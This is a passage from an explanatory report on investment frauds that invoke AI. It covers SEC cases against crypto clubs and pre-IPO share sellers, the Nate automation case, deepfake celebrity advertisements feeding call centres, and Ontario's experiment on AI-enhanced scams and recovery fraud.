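The SEC's name had helped to reassure customers, and the platforms later used it to frighten them. In June 2024 Morocoin announced that the SEC and an "MSB regulatory authority" were investigating it and would freeze all accounts for about three years. It gave customers ten days to withdraw their money and offered to speed up the process for an extra fee. Berge and Cirkor posted similar notices in January 2025. Some customers paid, but none of them got their money back.

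### Where the complaints allege real AI

The Morocoin case involves AI in all three roles a fraud can give it. The clubs claimed that AI generated their trading signals, but the SEC alleges that the software did not exist. AI Wealth's professor also said that an AI program had valued SatCommTech at $20 billion. With NeuralNet, which claimed to combine AI with neuroscience and robotics, AI was part of the supposed asset.

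The SEC alleges only one real use of AI, which was in recruitment. Some of the clubs' social media advertisements contained deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. The SEC spends one sentence of its 29-page complaint on this and does not say how many such advertisements there were or how many victims had seen one. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* reports that "many" of the advertisements used deepfakes, which is stronger than the SEC's "some".

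In the published accounts of Cryptoaiml and TSAI, AI appears only as something the operators advertised. They could pose as Citadel Securities' president by copying text from a web page. Much of the rest of the work was writing messages, and a language model could have drafted the market commentary, corrected the English and supplied different voices for the invented investors. By August 2024 this would have been cheap and easy, so it would not be surprising if the operators had done it.

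To prove fraud, the SEC doesn't need to know whether the operators used AI to write the chats, and it has few ways to find out. Investigators would need the operators' devices, account records from an AI company or testimony from somebody who worked on the chats. In these cases they have the messages that victims received, which rarely show how the sender wrote them.

These cases are therefore weak evidence about how much AI tools help fraudsters, although blocking the deepfake advertisements might have kept some people out of the Morocoin clubs.

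### Why the SEC sues shell companies

All seven Morocoin defendants are companies, as are the four in the Cryptoaiml and TSAI cases. The SEC thinks people overseas probably operate those four, according to *SEC Charges Entities in $15 Million Investment Confidence Scams Run via WhatsApp* (2026).

In the Morocoin case, the SEC found that one person in Beijing had paid to register AI Wealth, Lane Wealth and Zenith. It also found that the holders of the platforms' internet accounts were in China and Malaysia, and that some of the money passed through accounts held by Chinese or Burmese people in Southeast Asia. But someone who pays a registration fee may only be an agent who sets up companies for clients, and criminals often use accounts in other people's names. To sue any of these people for fraud, the SEC would have to show what they did and knew.

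The company is much easier to sue than its owners. Incorporating in Colorado or Washington makes it a legal entity there, so an American court can have jurisdiction over it even if nobody can find the owners.

The SEC does name people when it can. In its first cases of this kind, it charged five entities and three individuals over the platforms NanoBit and CoinW6 (SEC, 2024). The NanoBit defendants didn't come to court, and in June 2026 a judge entered a default judgment against four entities and two individuals, according to the SEC's *NanoBit Limited, et al* (2026).

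AI Investment Education Foundation, one of the Morocoin clubs, was a shell company. In June 2024 it filed a Form ADV saying that it managed $1 million from an office in Denver, but the business that occupied the office had never heard of it. The SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) reports that the agency sued over the form in November 2025 and won by default in April 2026. The court imposed a penalty of $1,182,254 for the false form, about 1.7 times the losses that the SEC had traced to the club. The SEC can collect the penalty only if it finds assets that the company owns.

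The court also barred the company, its owners and its executive officers from filing as an exempt reporting adviser. The bar could matter if investigators ever identify the owners. Until then, the same people can register a new company under another name. The state of Washington had already dissolved AI Wealth when the SEC sued it, so ordering that company to obey the law would change very little.

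A court order to repay stolen money gives the SEC a claim on anything it later finds in a shell company's name. In the Morocoin case, the operators used at least 27 American bank accounts but had moved the money overseas long before the lawsuit. The SEC's complaint may still help because it lists 15 crypto wallet addresses. Exchanges can watch for money from those addresses and freeze it if it arrives.

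When the SEC sues over a false form rather than theft, it does not have to wait for victims. It can check the form by calling the telephone number, visiting the address and asking for records. The August 2026 cases concerned forms from 2025 and 2026, whereas the agency sued Cryptoaiml 18 months after that scheme had ended. The 38 supposed advisers' filings are also no longer on the SEC's website, so their operators can't send investors there.

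## Fraud in the sale of shares in AI companies

Morocoin's customers bought tokens of NeuralNet, which did not exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity are real AI companies, but small investors have had few ways to buy into them. A private company's shares belong mostly to its founders, employees and early backers, who can sometimes resell them privately. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market With Two Back-to-Back Actions*, cites an estimate of $120 billion for this resale market. Sellers may lie about the shares, and founders who sell stock in their own companies may also lie about the technology.

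### What an SPV investor owns

Small investors usually buy through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or fund that a manager sets up to hold a particular investment. The manager collects money from many people, who each own part of the SPV, and uses it to buy shares through the SPV. Because the SPV owns the shares, the AI company doesn't count the investors as shareholders and has no duty to tell them whether the SPV holds any. If the company later goes public, the manager should pass on the shares or the money from selling them, after taking fees.

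Some SPVs buy into another SPV instead of buying shares. Each manager in the chain can charge fees, and the investors at the end depend on every manager to hold what they claim.

### Hidden markups

Andrew Spaventa, a former broker on Long Island, ran 11 funds of this kind. The SEC (2026) alleges that his sales agents cold-called thousands of people, many of them retired, and raised more than $74 million from over 800 investors between December 2020 and June 2025. His companies allegedly bought stakes in private companies and resold them to his own funds at an average markup of about 46%.

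At that markup, $100 buys shares that cost Spaventa's companies about $68. If the shares then double in value, the investor has about $137 instead of $200.

One of the funds held Anthropic shares and raised $5.8 million in 2024. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* that the shares cost $32.62 to $41.53 each and investors paid $58.50, a markup of 41% to 79%. Anthropic's value has since risen so much that even these investors could make a large profit, if the fund's stake is real and the fund can collect what it is owed.

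The SEC's case depends on what agents told investors, because a markup is not fraud in itself. Spaventa's handbook allegedly told agents to say, "Unlike other firms, we have no hidden fees." If someone asked what the fund had paid for its shares, agents were allegedly supposed to say they didn't have that information. Spaventa denied the allegations when Gerut called him.

Prosecutors describe a similar method at Linqto, an online platform for pre-IPO shares. Its founder, William Sarris, allegedly promised "market" prices and then added markups that sometimes exceeded 200% (Kelly, 2026, *Executives of Linqto, bankrupt pre-IPO trading platform, face fraud charges*). With a 200% markup, $100 buys about $33 of stock. Sarris's lawyer says he is innocent, but his successor as chief executive, Joseph Endoso, has pleaded guilty to securities fraud and other charges.

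### Meyer Global and missing shares

A fund manager can also sell claims on more shares than the fund holds. If a fund holds 60 shares and sells claims on 100, its investors together can receive at most 60% of the shares they paid for.

The SEC alleges that StraightPath Venture Partners did this while raising at least $410 million from more than 2,200 people. In a parallel criminal case, prosecutors won convictions against StraightPath's principals at trial in November 2025, and the principals received prison sentences of eight to eleven years. Spaventa had put money from his first two funds into StraightPath's funds, so his investors were exposed to StraightPath's problems as well as his own fees.

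Owen Meyer's firm, Meyer Global Management, raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors, according to Gerut's *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the SEC accused Meyer and the firm of misappropriating at least $1.27 million through five schemes. The defendants had not responded in court by 2 October, when InvestmentNews published *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026).

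In one of the schemes, six investors put about $1,097,500 into a fund that was supposed to buy a stake in OpenAI. The deal fell through in March 2024, and the SEC alleges that Meyer's firm waited six months to tell the investors. About $168,000 allegedly went to a personal account, roughly three times the management fees they had agreed to pay. When the SEC sued, the fund still owed three of the investors about $195,000 and had about $15,600 in the bank.

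Another 13 people had invested about $1.1 million in a fund linked to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Meyer's fund tried to buy its stake through another fund, which refused to approve the transfer. The firm allegedly told investors that the investment had "closed" and sent them statements showing gains on shares it had never acquired. According to the SEC, $570,000 of the returned money went to a personal bank account, an exotic car company and a different fund.

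The most expensive failure began when one of Meyer's funds did not pay $46,020 it owed on a capital call, a demand for money that an investor has already promised to provide. The firm allegedly ignored three default notices and a lawsuit, and the fund forfeited SpaceX interests worth about $3.1 million. On the day SpaceX went public, the firm was still telling investors to "stay tuned" for news of their shares.

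About 45 investors in other SpaceX-linked funds still more than doubled their money. They had invested about $5.6 million, and they received about $13.1 million of the roughly $13.8 million that a court-appointed receiver later sent Meyer's firm to distribute. Investors with gains that large may not notice a small underpayment. The SEC alleges that the firm first required the 45 or so investors to sign away legal claims, then paid them about 5% less than its own calculations showed it owed.

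The remaining scheme concerned an online casino company. Meyer allegedly used $85,950 of investors' money as an interest-free loan and spent more than $18,000 in one night at a strip club. Those investors eventually got their money back.

In other cases the SEC alleges that sellers lied about having shares or access to them. On the day it sued Meyer, it also sued the two men behind Beyond Alpha Ventures, whom federal prosecutors also charged. Their marketing allegedly listed SpaceX and Musk's AI company, xAI, among holdings that the funds never had. They also raised nearly $6 million for other pre-IPO deals, including one in the AI software firm SandboxAQ, and allegedly put less than half of the money into those deals. In a separate complaint, the SEC (2026) accuses Giovanni Pennetta of lying to investors, who put in more than $10.5 million, about his access to shares in Anduril, a defence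 technology company.

### When the company refuses the buyer

Even a fund that has paid for shares may not be able to keep them. Many private companies let shareholders sell only with the company's approval. Anthropic (2026) says its bylaws restrict transfers of its common and preferred stock, and that any sale its board has not approved is void. It does not allow special purpose vehicles (SPVs) to acquire its shares, so someone who buys through one may have paid for a stake that Anthropic will not recognise.

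Anthropic also warns that sellers may produce fake stock certificates. In a May 2026 notice, it listed eight platforms as unauthorised (Quartz, 2026) and said that anyone offering its shares to the general public was probably committing fraud or selling something that might have no value. By August, Anthropic had removed the mention of fraud from that sentence and listed only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, but it added that removing a firm from the list did not mean approving it.

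OpenAI has warned that unauthorised transfers of its shares could break US securities laws (Stone, 2026, *Anthropic Pre-IPO Shares Offer?*). Crypto tokens that promised indirect exposure to OpenAI and Anthropic shares fell sharply in price after the warnings.

These warnings may overstate how much a company can control. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes SPVs that sign a contract with an authorised shareholder instead of buying the shares. The shareholder might, for example, keep the stock and promise to hand over the proceeds later. The company sees no transfer, so it can hardly police the arrangement. Under Delaware law, a restriction that a company adopts after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if they agree to it, so some older shares may be free of it.

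An investor in such an SPV may have a valid claim, but it depends on a promise from a shareholder the investor doesn't know. If the shareholder refuses to pay, the SPV has to sue, and its manager may have little money or desire to do so. Anthropic declined to tell Axios whether it approves share transfers, which makes it harder for an investor to check a seller's claim that the board has agreed to one.

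Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares. A listing can also expose SPVs that don't hold the shares they claimed to, because their investors then expect to receive shares or money. But early shareholders often agree not to sell for several months after a listing, so an honest manager may also have to ask investors to wait.

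Stone wrote in late October that offers of pre-IPO Anthropic shares were already circulating, but named no seller or victim. None of the cases above concerns forged Anthropic shares, and the SEC's complaint about Spaventa's Anthropic fund is mainly about the price. Any fraud around the listing may take years to reach court. For example, SEC staff began an inquiry into Spaventa's business in 2023, and the agency sued in 2026.

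### Nate's automatic shopping

Investors in Nate received real shares in a real company. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 to build an app that would complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. The app was supposed to use AI to choose the right size, enter the address and pay.

The SEC's complaint (2025) alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. Before a venture capital fund invested, one of its employees asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC says workers were completing virtually all orders manually at the time. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

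Two funds invested $4 million each in early 2020, and Nate sold about $34 million more in shares in 2021. The SEC puts the total at more than $42 million. Saniger also sold about $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. A news article cast doubt on the technology in June 2022, and Nate then failed to raise more money. It shut down in January 2023 and returned nothing to its shareholders.

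These investors were professionals, and at least one tested the product. But Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to ensure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. Saniger had allegedly told one fund that an average order took ten seconds, so an investor could have learned more by ordering from an email address Nate did not recognise and timing the order.

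Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret, according to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Sellers of AI trading bots give a similar excuse.

Whether software or people filled in the form mattered to investors, even though customers still received their shoes. Software can process a million more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. Investors who believed the 97% figure thought they were buying a business that could grow cheaply.

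Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026 the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

### Where exaggeration becomes fraud

The SEC charged Saniger under general securities laws from 1933 and 1934, which do not mention AI. To prove its main claim, the SEC must show that he made an untrue statement of fact, or made other statements misleading by omitting a fact, in connection with the sale of a security. The fact must be material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The SEC must also show that he knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it. Unlike an investor suing for damages, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied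 on the statement or lost money.

Saniger's alleged fraud was telling investors that Nate's AI already worked and giving them a specific figure. The case against him would be weak if he had only called the technology revolutionary, because courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, which reasonable investors ignore. A sincere forecast is also not fraud merely because it turns out to be wrong, and Nate did employ data scientists who were trying to make the AI work.

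Saniger's lawyers may point out that he qualified the figure, writing that it covered only "the automation piece" and assumed that Nate's users represented the entire world. A jury could conceivably read it as an estimate of what the software could do. But the investor had asked about the failure rate "today", and the SEC argues that the answer implied most purchases needed no human.

The case does not require a legal definition of AI. In late 2021 Nate began using bots, simple programs that follow a set procedure on particular websites. Whether bots count as AI is debatable, but Saniger had already made the distinction himself when he told investors that Nate was not a bot and that bots crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

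Quinn Emanuel compares Nate with Theranos, the blood-testing company. Theranos told investors that its own device could run a wide range of tests, but according to the SEC, it processed most samples on modified commercial machines. Both companies allegedly hid from investors how they produced their results.

Delphia and Global Predictions, the two advisers that settled AI-washing charges in 2024, had made vaguer claims. Delphia said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that both phrases, which sound like ordinary advertising, described capabilities the firms did not have. It used the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which holds advisers to a stricter standard than most sellers because advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global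 Predictions paid $175,000.

Both firms settled, so no court decided whether such slogans are specific enough to count as fraud. Quinn Emanuel describes the Saniger case as the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. Even a conviction would leave it unclear whether slogans count as fraud, because his alleged lie was much more specific.

The SEC alleged that Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its public offering that its AI had prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products, and that it had no data to support the claim. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related case and was sentenced to a year and a day, but prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud.

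Some frauds at AI companies involve no false claim about AI. In 2024 prosecutors accused Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of the education start-up AllHere, of inflating the company's finances and charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (Justice Department, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, settled with the SEC in August 2026 over alleged misstatements about its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

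## Deepfake endorsements and the call centres behind them

In May 2024 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) warned the public about Quantum AI, a supposed platform that claimed to use artificial intelligence to trade crypto. According to the SFC's *Alert List* (2024), its promoters appeared to be using deepfake videos and photos of Elon Musk to convince people he had developed the technology. They also seemed to run a fake news site claiming that people in Hong Kong were already earning huge returns. Haldane's *Elon Musk deepfake crypto scam highlights risks* reports that the regulator asked the police to block the websites, which were offline about a week later.

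Blocking a few websites could not end the fraud, because advertisers in many countries use the name Quantum AI. Kirui reported in *The Trouble With "Quantum" Profits* (2026) that the SFC warned in January 2026 about a product with a similar pitch, "AI-based quantum high-frequency trading", whose sellers promised returns of 3% to 8% a month.

### From the advertisement to the first deposit

Affiliate marketers, who earn a fee for each customer they bring to another business, often place these advertisements for fraudsters. In *THE HUNT*, Qurium, a Swedish organisation that investigates online abuse, used leaked files to reconstruct how one network of call centres run from Israel found its victims.

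The network created web pages for offers such as Bitcoin 360 AI. It listed the offers on a tracking platform, where affiliates could see which countries and languages it wanted and what it would pay. Affiliates then bought advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X and other sites, often using a celebrity's name. Many of the advertisements were for a generic product such as Quantum AI, while the call centres used about 40 other brand names with the people who responded. A victim who looked up the brand name the call centre gave would therefore not have found a regulator's warning about Quantum AI.

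Anyone who clicked on the advertisement reached a form asking for a name and phone number. The tracking platform recorded which affiliate had sent the person and passed the details to a call centre. An agent then phoned and asked for a first deposit of €250, sometimes getting it within 20 minutes.

Other investigators have found the same route. DFRLab's *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024) describes groups of Facebook pages and websites that targeted Spanish speakers in Spain and Latin America. The advertisers put fake voices on clips of public figures, collected contact details and promised that someone would call to help with a first investment, usually of at least $250. Many of the videos promoted Quantum AI, which Spain's securities regulator denied having authorised. Hong Kong's alert contains similar clues in the web addresses it lists.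 One includes a tag that Google adds when somebody clicks on an advertisement, and another has a field that affiliate marketers use to record who sent a visitor.

The network paid affiliates about $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, four times the deposit itself. The rate depended on how much the call centres expected to take from that person. Qurium (2025) gives $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard. Only about one in 14 people who registered made a deposit, so at $1,000 per depositor, each completed registration form was worth about $71 to the affiliate, who made a profit if forms cost less than that to obtain. Affiliates therefore have a reason to use deepfakes, since a video that persuades more viewers to register reduces the advertising cost of each form.

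Investigators disagree about how much the affiliates knew. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, found no evidence that the marketing firms knew they were serving scammers. Qurium says they did know, citing the unusually high fees, the payments in crypto and the software that hides an advertisement's real content from outsiders. An affiliate that invents a celebrity endorsement knows the advertisement is false, even if it never learns what happens on the phone.

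### Inside the call centres

The files Qurium used came from a 1.9-terabyte leak that an anonymous source gave to Swedish Television. OCCRP, Swedish Television and about 30 other news organisations published their findings in March 2025 as "Scam Empire". The files covered two operations, one in Georgia and the other spread across Israel and several European countries. The two used similar scripts and some of the same suppliers, but reporters found no evidence that the same people controlled both.

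| | Georgian operation | Israeli/European operation |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the records | May 2022 to February 2025 | January 2021 to December 2024 |
| Money received | $35.3 million | At least $240 million |
| People who paid | 6,179 | Over 26,000 |
| Average per person | About $5,700 | About $9,200 |
| Staff | About 85 | At least 480 |
| Platform brands | 7 | 79 |

Qurium says the larger network expected to take at least $14,000 from the average depositor. The payment records suggest it took about a third less, still around nine times the usual commission.

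Clients of the larger operation's unlicensed platforms withdrew about 2% of the money they paid in, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. Backward Hat Capital allegedly paid out about 45% of what it raised. The call centres did not need satisfied investors because they found new victims through advertisements. Four of the larger operation's brands had South African licences, and clients of those brands withdrew about 10% of what they paid in. Some of these clients told reporters they did not think they had been scammed, although agents had pestered them to invest more than they could afford.

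Reporters reached 182 people in the records, and 166 of them said they had been scammed. Their confirmed losses exceeded $21 million, or about $127,000 each, far above the average in either operation. So they had probably lost much more than most victims, and their stories show what the call centres did to their most profitable targets.

*Scam empire*, the project's main article, available through the European Press Prize, describes how the Georgian operation divided the work. New recruits joined the "conversion" team, which phoned people who had registered and got a first deposit from them. The recruits then praised a "senior" colleague and handed the client over to this colleague on the "retention" team, whose job was to extract as much money as possible. Agents worked at desks for different languages and used false names that suited their desk's language. The best earned more than $20,000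 in some months, in a country where the average monthly income was about $750.

Annika Gustafson, a retired Swedish journalist in her late 60s, needed money for dental work when she answered a Facebook advertisement in October 2023. A conversion agent persuaded her to pay about $250 to join a platform called Golden Currencies. A few minutes later she heard from "Anthony", who said he was a senior financial adviser in Britain but was actually in Tbilisi, Georgia. He told her she had already made $19.

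Anthony had her install AnyDesk, a program that let him see her screen and guide her through each transaction. He offered her a "risk free" investment in Tesla for $2,500, and three days later the platform showed a balance of $6,288, though none of her money had gone into Tesla. He then proposed a larger investment in bitcoin and helped her apply for loans until a lender agreed to provide about €9,000.

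Wise, an online payment company, blocked her attempt to transfer the money. Anthony directed her to a little-known crypto exchange instead and coached her to tell the bank that nobody had helped her and that she was not sharing her screen. When she tried to withdraw the €74,000 she believed she had, she received a notice about suspected money laundering and a demand for another large payment. When she told Anthony that she was considering suicide, he advised her to borrow from relatives, friends or neighbours.

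Some people stopped much sooner. Simon Willis, a film worker interviewed for The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025), lost only his first €250. An agent called "Josh" showed him small gains, then asked for a "commission" before he could withdraw them. The operation had probably paid an affiliate several times that €250 to find Willis, so it would have lost money on him, but a few victims paid enough to cover many such losses.

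### How much the deepfakes contribute

A fake news story, not a deepfake, drew Gustafson in. It said a famous Swedish television host had found a way to earn money while sleeping. She suspected a hoax at first, but the story seemed to come from a journalist at *Aftonbladet*, a well-known newspaper, who had checked the claim. Anyone who can copy a newspaper's layout can make such a page without AI.

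Many of the other advertisements worked the same way. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) describes a fake article in the leaked files that carried the logo of Canada's CTV News. The article claimed that the actor Sandra Oh had revealed a secret trading platform on a talk show and signed up the host on air. OCCRP's separate investigation, *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, found fake news stories about the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford that led readers to dubious brokers.

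Some victims did see videos. A British man whom reporters call Mark lost at least £25,000 of an inheritance, and said his losses began when he watched a video of the television presenter Ben Fogle talking about trading. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre described a man who lost $80,000 in crypto after watching a deepfake interview with Musk and filling in a form. These accounts show that deepfakes can draw in victims, but they don't show whether a fake article would also have drawn in these two men.

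Mark's video also shows how hard the evidence is to preserve. Fogle's lawyers never found the footage, and Fogle could not see the advertisements by searching for them because the advertisers showed them only to selected people. Facebook removed fake articles about Fogle after receiving a legal letter, but others soon appeared. (What the law requires platforms to do about such advertisements is a separate matter.)

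The leak also shows other uses of AI. Anthony's computer held a doctored British passport with an AI-generated image. An agent in the larger operation told a hesitant woman that its "AI-based system" would trade for her automatically. But the more than 20,000 hours of recorded calls show people doing the work that brought in most of the money. A deepfake can get someone to leave a phone number, but Anthony needed dozens of calls to get Gustafson's savings.

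### Arrests in Spain and trials elsewhere

Spanish police arrested six people in April 2025 on suspicion of a fraud that caused losses of about €19 million. Police said the fraud started with deepfake advertisements. Murcia Today's *AI-powered crypto scam swindles €19 million from Alicante victims* (2025) reports that the group used AI to create advertisements featuring well-known public figures and allegedly used algorithms to choose whom to target. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the group had operated for at least two years and also used romance baiting.

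The suspects are accused of fraud, money laundering and forging documents, according to Finance Magnates' *These investment scammers made 19m by hitting victims three times*. Police cite the AI advertisements in explaining how the fraud worked, not as a separate offence. Police linked the group to 208 frauds. If these account for the full €19 million, the average loss was about €91,000. Police had blocked just over €100,000, or about 0.5% of the total.

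Georgian prosecutors opened an inquiry after the Scam Empire articles appeared. They have since charged 11 people, and a court has frozen the assets of the alleged organisers and employees, according to JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres*. But the Georgian news outlet Monitor watched another Tbilisi office for six months and says it saw several of the same people and cars there. It reported this to prosecutors in July 2026. The office closed after Monitor announced it would publish its findings.

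In a related bribery case, a Tbilisi court sentenced Andria Liluashvili to 12 years in prison in July 2026 for passing call centres' bribes to a relative, Grigol Liluashvili, who then headed the State Security Service. Prosecutors say the security chief received $1.365 million in 2021 and 2022 for protecting the call centres, and he is under arrest on bribery charges. OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) reports that the court heard Andria Liluashvili's case behind closed doors and that his lawyer says there was no evidence of bribery. Outsiders therefore cannot assess the evidence. If the allegation is true, it would help explain how hundreds of people could go to work at such offices every day.

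A court in Leipzig has convicted a manager from another operation that had call centres in Georgia and Israel. It sentenced him to five years and three months in June 2026, according to Tsivi Zari (2026) in *Meanwhile, in German Courts*. He confessed and paid more than €200,000 towards compensation. The judgment covers 599 German-speaking victims, and prosecutors estimate that the operation caused more than €4 million in damage in Germany.

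In July 2026 Dutch police announced the arrest of the alleged mastermind of a network with about two dozen call centres and more than 700 staff. The Record's *Dutch police dismantle global crypto investment scam, arrest alleged mastermind* puts the network's alleged takings at over €100 million a month. That would be about €140,000 per employee. The Israeli/European operation in the leak took about $5 million a month, or roughly $10,000 per employee. The Dutch network may have been far more efficient, but the difference is large enough to be a reason to wait for the evidence in court before accepting the €100 million figure.

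### The Ontario experiment

Court files do not compare people who see AI-made advertisements with people who see others, but an experiment can. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the Canadian province's market regulator, ran one with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. In the experiment, described in the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), 2,010 Canadian adults each received $10,000 in pretend money to invest through a simulated social media feed.

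The feed contained six posts, three honest and three fraudulent. Each set offered an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock), an automated investment service and a cryptocurrency. Participants had to invest the full $10,000 but could divide it as they liked. Part of their real payment depended on how their choices performed over 12 simulated months.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw conventional scams, based on real posts, with features such as guaranteed returns, pressure to act quickly and bad grammar. The other three saw "AI-enhanced" versions. For the fund, the researchers used generative AI to correct the errors and make the wording more persuasive. They presented the automated service as an AI trading algorithm, and promoted the cryptocurrency with an AI-generated video of a supposed industry expert. They did not test deepfakes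 of real people because they considered it inappropriate.

Two of the groups that saw the AI-enhanced scams also received help. One first saw an "inoculation", a post from a trusted source that showed an example of a scam and listed common warning signs. The other had a simulated browser plug-in that labelled suspicious posts as medium or high risk.

| Group | Participants | Average put into scams |
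|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams with inoculation | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams with plug-in | 489 | $3,682 |

People who saw the AI-enhanced scams put $967, or 22%, more into them than people who saw the conventional ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published spread of the answers, runs from about $640 to $1,290. The inoculation reduced the amount invested by 10%, and the plug-in reduced it by 31%.

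Someone who divided the money equally among the six posts would have put $5,000 into scams. The first group put in somewhat less, so its members apparently recognised some of the warning signs. The second group, which saw the AI-enhanced versions, put in slightly more. On average, the enhancements removed whatever advantage people had gained from spotting a clumsy fraud.

It is less clear how much of this effect came from AI. The researchers changed the grammar, format and sales pitch all at once, and the new pitch used AI as a selling point. A competent human editor could have corrected the first post, and a seller does not need an AI tool to claim to have a trading algorithm. The experiment would support a stronger conclusion about the tools if another group had seen scams polished by hand.

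The plug-in result also depends on the generous assumption that the software labels every scam. In the simulation, it also labelled one honest post. The OSC's averages imply that participants put about $1,060 into that post, compared with about $2,630 into each of the two unlabelled honest posts. They put about $1,230 into the average scam, so they avoided the wrongly labelled honest post at least as much as the real frauds. The colour of the label made little difference. If a real plug-in flagged many honest businesses, it would harm them considerably, or users would learn to ignore it.

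Educating people about fraud before they encounter it is cheap. The OSC cites an American study in which educational videos reduced people's willingness to invest in frauds by 44%, but the effect faded over six months unless the researchers repeated the lesson.

A simulated investment can show which of several posts people find more attractive when everything else is the same, but not that AI increases real losses by 22%. Participants could not keep their money in the bank, as most people do when they see such an advertisement, or ask a relative for advice, and half of them finished within five and a half minutes. The OSC argues that the true effect could be larger, since real deepfakes may be more convincing than its video. It could also be smaller, because people may take more care with their own savings. Nobody phoned the participants afterwards, whereas Gustafson lost most of her money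 through phone calls.

### Counting deepfake fraud

News stories often say that deepfake fraud has risen by hundreds or thousands of per cent. Haldane's article about Quantum AI, for example, gives a rise of 1,530% in deepfake incidents in the Asia-Pacific region. This matches a figure for 2022 to 2023 published by Sumsub, which sells identity checks. Sumsub detects deepfakes when people try to pass its clients' checks, such as when opening an account under a false name, so its figure would not include a fake video of Musk on Facebook or a person who lost money after watching one.

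A company that sells protection against deepfakes benefits when people worry about them, though that does not make its figures wrong. Its count can also rise because it gains clients or improves its detection software. Without the starting number, a percentage doesn't show the scale of the increase, since a 1,530% rise could be from 10 cases to 163 or from 10,000 to 163,000.

Official counts are better for measuring investment fraud as a whole, but they seldom separate out deepfakes. Singapore recorded 6,814 investment scams of all kinds in 2024, according to Scam.SG's *News Summary* (2025). In Canada, reported losses from all fraud and cybercrime rose about 40%, from $380 million in 2021 to $530 million in 2022, according to figures cited by the OSC. Investment scams accounted for $308.6 million of the 2022 total. Only about one in ten victims reports to the police, so these totals can change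 because more or fewer victims report, even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

Total fraud losses can rise by 40% while deepfakes increase much faster, if deepfakes were very rare to begin with. Suppose one scam in a thousand used a deepfake and the number of such scams then increased by 1,530%. If the total number of scams stayed the same, fewer than 2% would use a deepfake.

To produce an official count, police would have to establish what each victim saw. Many victims can't tell an AI-generated video from a real clip with a new soundtrack, and the advertisement has often disappeared by the time they complain. Hong Kong's warning, Australia's case and the Spanish arrests confirm that fraudsters use deepfakes to sell investments, but they don't show how fast the practice is growing.

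### Recovery scams

People who have lost money to one fraud are good targets for another. In a recovery scam, someone offers to get the money back but first asks for a payment or personal details. The leaked files show call centre agents doing this to their own victims. Once a client realised what had happened, the agent's colleagues often took over and posed as police or tax officials who could release the lost funds for a fee. They knew the victim's name, the platform and the amount lost, as a real investigator might.

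The Spanish suspects allegedly stole from the same people three times. The third time, they allegedly posed as agents of Europol, the European Union's police agency, or as others who claimed to have recovered the money. A victim who has already paid €50,000 may think another €5,000 is a reasonable price to get it back.

Real authorities can also use records of earlier payments to find victims. Between 2013 and 2017 the government of Western Australia monitored money transfers and wrote to people who appeared to be sending money to scammers, including people who had not asked for help. The letters explained why officials suspected fraud. According to a study that the OSC cites, 73% of recipients stopped sending money to the places concerned and another 13% sent less, though some of them would probably have stopped anyway.

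Fraudsters can imitate that kind of official contact. On 23 October 2026, Singapore's police warned of a surge in Facebook advertisements that used AI-generated images of police officers to promote scam recovery services. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) describes how the advertisements led to a form for contact details. The site then asked for a one-time password sent to the person by WhatsApp or text message, which could give the fraudsters access to the person's accounts. Qurium's advice that real officials do not demand money over the phone would not have helped here, because the fraudsters asked only for a phone number and a code.

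## Meta's scam advertising and the laws on platform responsibility

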